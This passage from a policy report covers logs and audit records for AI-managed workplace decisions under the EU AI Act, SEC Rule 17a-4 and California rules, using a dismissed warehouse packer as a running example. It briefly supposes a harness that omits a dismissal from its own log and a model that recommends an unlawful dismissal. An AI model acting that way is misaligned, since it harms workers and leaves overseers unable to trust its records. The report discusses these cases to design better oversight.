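Keeping a second record takes few computing resources. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiment needed 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action and recording it before it happens added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a decision such as a dismissal. Matching records from unrelated systems is likely to cost an employer more than the computing, because each log format needs its own rules.

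Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full copy of an AI manager's messages could include sickness notes, complaints about colleagues and descriptions of camera footage. The employer would have a second store of sensitive data to protect, and an outside company could have one too. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger evidence means more records that last longer, and suggest applying the strongest protection only to the records an audit's conclusion depends on. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim.

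That advice works for a claim about approvals, but it makes the ledger less useful. A short record of each dismissal letter and its approval would reveal a dismissal missing from the harness's log, but not the blocked draft that cited the packer's sick leave, because nobody would have known to keep that draft. As a compromise, an employer could store full copies for a short time, give the union only their hashes, and preserve the relevant messages whenever the agent proposes a warning or dismissal.

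Relying on each additional record also means trusting the company that supplies it. The approval system's supplier might be able to edit the system's log, as Fujitsu's staff could edit branch accounts. A model supplier might be reluctant to hand over messages in which its model recommended an unlawful dismissal. Even the top evidence grade depends on the hardware maker and the outside witness being honest and secure.

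Using several unrelated companies reduces this risk, because a false account would have to match all their records. The packer can check some of these records herself. Her bank statement shows when her pay stopped, and if she kept the dismissal letter, she can compare its hash with the hash in the approval log.

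## Logging duties in the EU AI Act and in US securities rules

The packer can compare her dismissal letter with the approval log only if someone has kept the log. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require software suppliers and employers to keep the logs of certain workplace systems for at least six months. US securities firms already have to keep their records for years, under a rule that also controls how anyone can change them.

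### Which workplace systems the AI Act covers

The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. For employment, the list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or termination, allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. Legislators included them because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to *Recital 57*.

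The European Commission's *Employment* page gives as examples of high-risk programs one that assigns the best shifts to punctual workers and one that suspends a self-employed tutor whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A program that tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk, as long as they can ignore it without penalty and the platform keeps no register of who ignored it.

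The Commission would exempt a tool that turns entries from a timekeeping application into monthly attendance reports, provided it doesn't score or flag anyone. This leaves a significant gap for the packer, because if her manager changes her finishing time from 18:10 to 17:30 in the timekeeping application, the exempt tool will pass the false time to whoever appraises her, with no duty to log anything. Suppliers that rely on an exemption must still document their reasons before selling the product.

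Software is an AI system under the Act only if it infers from its input how to generate an output. Horizon's accounts and Amazon's count of warnings in Baltimore would probably fall outside this definition. But the tutor's suspension also seems to follow a fixed rule once the software has calculated the score, so the boundary is uncertain. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* on 19 May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The guidelines may help, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

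### What suppliers and employers must record and keep

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the employer that uses it. An employer that builds its own system is both. An employer can also become the provider by adapting a general-purpose AI assistant to decide on dismissals.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page says these records are for identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use, but does not list resolving disputes with workers as a purpose.

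The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Employment systems have no such list, so the Act does not require a record of which manager checked the packer's scores before dismissing her.

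Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, which it must keep for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A worker could reasonably argue that six months is too short for a system whose warnings count towards dismissal for a year.

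Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The packer's union can then ask, before the software scores anyone, what it will log and when it will delete the entries.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

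### The postponement to December 2027

Providers and deployers originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date extends this exemption to every later copy of the same model. For example, if a supplier first sells a scoring program in November 2027, a warehouse could buy a copy in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs, provided the supplier had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

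Few suppliers will leave AI software unchanged for years, so the definition of a significant change matters a great deal. Andon Labs, for example, ran Luna on more than one language model within a few months. Replacing the model can change whom the software recommends for dismissal, which is a good reason to treat the replacement as a significant change, but the regulation does not settle whether it is one.

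### Who writes the log, changes it and holds a copy

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone outside the system to record what it does. A harness that writes the only log of its own actions could comply, even though an integrity check on that log would not reveal a dismissal the harness had left out.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 also do not specify who may alter an entry, and they do not require the system to preserve the original. An employer that edits the packer's score and keeps the edited file for six months has arguably failed to keep the log that the system generated. But without a hash, an edit history or an outside copy, the packer would have trouble proving the edit.

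The limit to logs "under their control" creates a further problem when several companies run the software. An employer that sees only a dashboard may say that its supplier controls the logs. If the supplier does control them and is the provider, it has to keep them. The company that supplies the underlying language model may have its own copy of every request, like the copies Dai and colleagues used to check their ledger. But if that company is not the provider of the personnel system, these articles do not require it to keep its copy.

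None of the three articles entitles the packer to a copy of the log. She could ask for her personal data under the GDPR, and the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions. Public authorities have stronger powers. Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to logs under the provider's control when the authority makes a reasoned request. An equality regulator can also ask the authority that supervises AI products to obtain documents from the provider or employer.

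That authority must act "without undue delay", but the EU has set no deadline in days, and no provision expressly pauses the six-month period when a request is made. The EU's AI Office can order a company to retain data, but it supervises only certain systems, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms.

National governments can fill these gaps because Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them adopt rules that protect workers better and encourage collective agreements that do so. A union could negotiate for longer log retention, a ban on silent edits and a weekly copy for each worker.

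### Technical standards and the Singapore Consensus

Standards could supply some of the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in August. Zhao and colleagues could not read either standard, so it remains unclear whether either requires an independent record.

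The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a public draft on the identity of AI agents. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven fields that each record must contain. One field is the action that the agent requested, but none covers details such as the recipient of an email. A record that meets these minimum requirements could therefore show that an agent sent a dismissal letter at 14:02 without showing who received it.

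The IETF's draft, which is unfinished and creates no legal duty, is stricter about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation only if the system links it to a permission from a separate authorisation server. The manager who typed "fine" into the agent's chat would not have satisfied this rule. Zhao and colleagues want future guidance to ask every organisation to name a second writer for each type of consequential action.

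The general idea has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. It places auditability under design and development, alongside giving agents no more access than they need and making their identity traceable. It also notes that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for agents. A duty limited to logs under one company's control can therefore miss useful records.

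### Rule 17a-4 and the choice of storage

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has much more detailed requirements for broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep many records for three or six years, depending on the type.

From 1997, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, which lets a firm use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the time of each and, where applicable, the person responsible. The firm must be able to recreate the original record from the trail.

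The SEC made this change because write-once storage suited archives better than working databases, which staff update constantly. Firms had complained that they kept separate write-once archives solely to satisfy the rule. The alternative lets them use the same system for their business and for regulators, and does not tie the rule to one storage technology.

Both options would have preserved the packer's original finishing time. With write-once storage, her manager could only have added 17:30 as a correction, leaving 18:10 in place. With the audit trail, the manager could have changed the displayed time, but the system would have kept the old value, the time of the edit and the manager's name. The audit trail requires more trust, because someone who can bypass the editing software, as staff at some ELD suppliers apparently could, may be able to change a record without leaving an entry.

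The rule also requires someone to sign an undertaking to give regulators access to a firm's records if the firm fails to produce them. The signer used to be an outside company, but since the 2022 amendment it can be a senior executive of the firm who is able to retrieve the records. An outside company that stores a firm's records generally has to file its own undertaking with the SEC. These undertakings guarantee access for regulators, not for a firm's customers or employees, so a similar promise from Fujitsu would have helped subpostmasters only if it had covered them.

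Securely stored records can still be incomplete, because some messages never enter the storage system. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal devices and the firm had not kept the messages. A manager who discusses a dismissal on a private phone would leave the same gap in a personnel file.

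### California's four-year rule

Since 1 October 2025, California's anti-discrimination regulations have required employers to keep the data used by automated employment decision systems, and the results those systems produce, for four years. The period starts on the date of the record or of the related personnel action, whichever is later. Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

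Workers generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the data should still exist when they do. However, the regulations set no technical standard for storage, so an employer could keep the scores in a spreadsheet that any manager can edit.

The table compares the minimum requirements.

| | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | SEC Rule 17a-4 | California's regulations |
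|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The AI system, automatically | The firm or its contractor | Not specified |
| Protection against changes | Not specified | Write-once storage or an audit trail that can recreate the original | Not specified |
| Who keeps it | The provider and the deployer, if they control it | The firm, sometimes through a contractor | The employer |
| Minimum period | Six months | Three or six years for many records | Four years |
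| Who guarantees access if the company fails to give it | Nobody named | An executive or outside company that has signed an undertaking | Nobody named |

### From a low score to disclosure

Suppose the packer works for a European warehouse in 2028, and the warehouse's scoring software falls under the AI Act. The employer dismisses anyone who receives three warnings within 12 months, and deletes each week's log after exactly six months. The conveyor breaks down in three weeks, and each time the software gives her a low score. The dates below are invented.

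| Date | Event | Weeks with surviving logs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2028 | First low score and warning | January |
| 12 May 2028 | Second low score and warning | January, May |
| 14 July 2028 | Employer deletes the January log | May |
| 8 September 2028 | Third low score and warning | May, September |
| 11 September 2028 | Employer dismisses her | May, September |
| 25 September 2028 | She complains to a court | May, September |
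| 12 November 2028 | Employer deletes the May log | September |
| 15 January 2029 | Court orders disclosure | September |
| 12 February 2029 | Employer hands over its logs | September |
| 8 March 2029 | The September log reaches six months | None, unless someone has preserved it |

The January log disappears almost two months before the dismissal that depends on it. By the time the employer hands over its logs, she can check only one of the three warnings. If the court had issued its order eight weeks later, all the logs might have been gone.

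National law may require the employer to preserve evidence once the packer complains. If it stops deleting logs on 25 September, it will save those from May and September, but it can't recover January's. The employer could solve this by giving her the relevant log with each warning. Alternatively, it could keep each log for as long as its warning counts, and for six months after any dismissal that relies on it. All three logs would then last until at least 11 March 2029, a month after disclosure. California's retention period similarly runs from the personnel action if that comes later than the record.

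She also needs the maintenance tickets from those three weeks, but the AI Act's retention rule does not cover tickets in a separate system that uses no AI. The maintenance team could delete its January ticket after 90 days, long before her dismissal. Any record that a warning relies on, or that could disprove it, should therefore be kept for as long as the warning is.

### Longer retention, privacy and cost

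The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not necessarily conflict with the French ruling that 31 days was too long for Amazon to keep all its detailed data. The Act does not require an employment log to contain every scan, and its retention period is subject to data protection law. An employer could keep the weekly scores, the version of the scoring rule and the warnings, and delete most of the individual scans sooner.

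A larger archive can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. A manager who wants to dismiss a union supporter could search four years of scans for long pauses. The employer can reduce this risk by moving older logs to an archive that supervisors cannot open, allowing access only for a dispute or an audit, and recording who looked at what.

The packer may need to show that colleagues with equally low scores received no warnings. Keeping records only for workers who received warnings might protect privacy best, but it would leave out those colleagues. A better compromise is to keep everyone's weekly scores and warning decisions for the longer period, but to keep detailed scans that long only for weeks when the software recommended a warning, even if a manager cancelled it.

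Storage costs are a weak objection to keeping ordinary scan data. If 1,000 workers each scan 100 items an hour, eight hours a day for 250 days, they produce 200 million scans a year. At 200 bytes per scan, that is 40 gigabytes a year, or 160 gigabytes over four years, which fits on a laptop. Video footage and the full messages of an AI manager take up far more space and usually contain more private information.

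The greater expense is protecting the records, finding the right ones and removing other people's details before disclosure. A large warehouse can afford staff for this, but a shop with three employees probably can't. The shop's software supplier could build the edit history, deletion schedule and worker's copy once and spread the cost over all its customers. The supplier would then hold the evidence, so regulators should require it to sign an undertaking like the SEC's, extended to cover requests from workers.
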